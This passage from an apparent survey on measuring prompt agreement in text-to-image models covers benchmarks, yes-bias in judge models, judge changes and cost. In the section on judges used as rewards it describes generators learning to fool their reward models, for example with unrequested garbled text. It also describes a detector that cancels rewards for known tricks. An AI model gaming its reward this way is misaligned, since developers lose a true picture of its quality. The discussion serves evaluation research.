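Measures that check separate parts of the prompt can also show what changed. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) reports GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium before and after preference tuning. The overall score rose from 0.68 to 0.69 with DPO and to 0.73 with the paper's method, PNAPO. With PNAPO, the score for counting rose from 0.56 to 0.71, and the score for giving each of two objects the right colour rose from 0.52 to 0.62. These two skills account for about four-fifths of the overall gain, while the score for position stayed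 at 0.32. CLIPScore is weak on both skills, so it could have missed much of this gain. However, GenEval's object detector is outdated and may simply recognise the tuned model's objects more easily.

A judge model can rate how well an image matches its prompt separately from how good it looks. Hong and colleagues found better consistency on WISE after tuning Janus-Pro on HPS, and the judge there also rated realism and beauty.

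| Reward used in tuning | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS, a preference model | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| ORM, a judge of prompt agreement | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |

The preference model raised the beauty rating more, and the judge of prompt agreement raised the consistency rating more, as one would expect if the ratings measure different things. But the realism rating also rose with both rewards, even though both had led to distorted and duplicated objects. The judge that gave the ratings may have overlooked these flaws, or the images' good looks may have raised all three ratings, much like the halo effect in people.

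In Hong and colleagues' test with flawed and flawless images, ORM gave both images the same score in 149 of the 202 pairs. That is often the right result for a measure of prompt agreement, since a bent handle in one picture shouldn't change the score if both show a handbag to the left of a toaster. Hong and colleagues treat the ties as a weakness, which they are for a reward that should discourage flaws.

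The choice of measure can determine which of two tuned models appears better. *ToPO* (2026) compares its tuning method with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, using the same starting model, data order and number of updates in three pairs of runs. On average, ToPO scored higher on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, while Diffusion-DPO scored higher on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. Testing on more prompts wouldn't settle this disagreement if the two methods improved different qualities.

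Ban and colleagues have strong evidence of a preference gain in a recent generator. They tuned FLUX.2-dev and entered it on Arena, a website where users compare images without knowing which model made them. Its rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. Under the Elo formula,

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) = 0.60,

so people would choose the tuned model over its base about 60% of the time. The same recipe raised Ideogram-4 by about 20 points, which corresponds to 53%. The reward covered both general preference and prompt agreement, and the votes can't separate them. A checklist score for each base model and its tuned version would help, provided that it came from a different judge than the one used in training.

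### Bias towards "yes"

Most question-answering metrics are built so that the right answer to nearly every question is "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would therefore give every image a perfect score. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tests for a bias toward "yes" with pairs of slightly different questions, where the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. It measures the bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share that should have been "yes".

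Comparing a tuned model with its base doesn't remove the effect of this bias. Let h be the share of correct details that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong details that it accepts. Then

measured gain = (h − f) × real gain.

If the judge accepts 95% of correct details and 40% of wrong ones, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 5.5. A bias towards "no" also shrinks the measured gain, because the judge accepts fewer correct details. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models differ in which answer they favour, so developers have to measure the bias of the judge they use.

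Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, reduce the problem by asking each question twice, once suggesting that the answer is "yes" and once that it is "no". If P₁ is the probability that the model agrees with the right answer and P₂ the probability that it agrees with the wrong one, then

score = (P₁ + 1 − P₂) / 2.

A model that answers yes to every question gets 0.5 instead of 1. In the paper's test, the average score correlated with human ratings at 0.54 with only the positive question, 0.56 with only the negative one and 0.57 with both.

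Han and colleagues also had people mark each part of the prompt as present or absent, which makes it possible to estimate how much of a gain TIFA's answers could miss. Those answers matched the human marks for 62% to 65% of the parts, depending on the vision-language model. About half the parts were present, so h − f was only about 0.24 to 0.29, and a real gain of 10 points would appear as 2 or 3. A model that Han and colleagues trained on human marks was right 77% of the time, which would preserve a little over half the gain. These models date from 2024, and newer ones should miss less.

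Even if a measure answered every question correctly, its score would not reproduce people's overall ratings. When Han and colleagues averaged the human marks for the separate parts, the averages had a correlation of only 0.73 with human ratings of how well the same images matched their prompts overall. People may care more about a missing sheep than about a wrong shade of blue, but a simple average counts both errors equally.

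### When the judge changes

Kamath and colleagues advise against using closed models such as GPT-4o as judges because the company that runs them can update or withdraw them at any time. Unlike a CLIP checkpoint, such a judge may not give the same score next year.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change when the judge is switched. Its system combines an object detector, a language model that interprets the prompt, and a vision-language model that checks attributes. When Llama 4 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the language model and the vision-language model, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed by about 0.046 on average. A developer who scored the base model before such a switch and the tuned model after it could easily mistake this change for a loss from tuning.

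Scoring both models with the same judge removes most of the problem. Switching judges lowered the average scores of the six generators that Pramanik and colleagues tested by 0.039 to 0.056, so the difference between any two generators changed by at most 0.017. For spatial relations, the drop varied more, from 0.049 to 0.105, so the difference between two generators could change by up to 0.056.

Keeping the same judge for years is also a problem because VQAScore is less accurate on generators newer than the judge. Kamath and colleagues found this with all three versions of Qwen-VL they tried. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because a simple question about one object remains easy even when the image's style is unfamiliar. A developer can keep results comparable by rescoring the saved images of both models whenever the judge changes.

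### When the judge is also the reward

In Ban and colleagues' work, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answered the checklist questions during training, and the share of right answers was part of the reward. If the tuned generator learned to draw something that this model mistakes for a third pig, the same checklist would show better counting.

Ban and colleagues saw a similar failure with preference models. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, or on their own model trained on about five million Arena votes, the reward kept rising after image quality had started to fall. To counter this, they use the same Qwen model to check for known tricks, such as adding garbled text that nobody requested, and cancel any positive preference reward for an image that contains one. Images get no extra reward for avoiding these tricks, so training is less likely to teach the generator to fool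 the detector. This works only for tricks that the developers have already noticed.

Switching to a different measure doesn't make the evaluation independent if both measures rely on related models. Kamath and colleagues run Soft-TIFA on Qwen3-VL, DynEval is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, and WeGenBench's checklist uses Qwen3.5. A generator tuned against one Qwen model could score too high on all three if the models share mistakes. A judge from another model family would be a better check, and having people review a sample of the images would be better still.

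### Cost and overall comparison

Question-answering metrics also take more computing. Scoring one generator on GenEval 2 with Soft-TIFA requires answering 5,200 questions, compared with computing 800 cosine similarities for CLIPScore. DynEval-4B generates about 14 quality questions for an image with up to five objects and 67 for one with 16 to 20, in addition to its questions about the prompt. This is practical for a final evaluation, but less so for checking every saved version of a model during training.

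| Measure | Evidence that it registers improvement | What can hide or mimic a gain in agreement | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Rises after most preference tuning; drops when objects are missing | Weak on number, position and word order; affected by style | One cosine |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | Rise more than CLIPScore after most tuning | Better looks raise them without better agreement | One cosine |
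| GenEval | Showed gains in counting and colour after tuning | Outdated detector; nearly solved prompts | One detector run, plus CLIP for colours |
| VQAScore | Rose for PiCo, but not for the fine-tuned GORS | Yes-bias; less accurate on newer generators | One question |
| TIFA, DSG | Change only when an answer changes | Scores near the maximum; badly written questions | Several questions |
| Soft-TIFA | Rose 8.2 points after one kind of tuning; matched the human order of eight models | Full coverage needs template prompts; judge may share errors with the reward | 3 to 10 questions on GenEval 2 |
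| WeGenBench's reasoning judge | Ranks models well (0.91), pairs less well (0.75) | Untested on tuned models with separate human ratings | One written review |
| DynEval-4B | High correlations with human ratings | Half the score is for image quality; questions vary with the image | Often dozens of questions |
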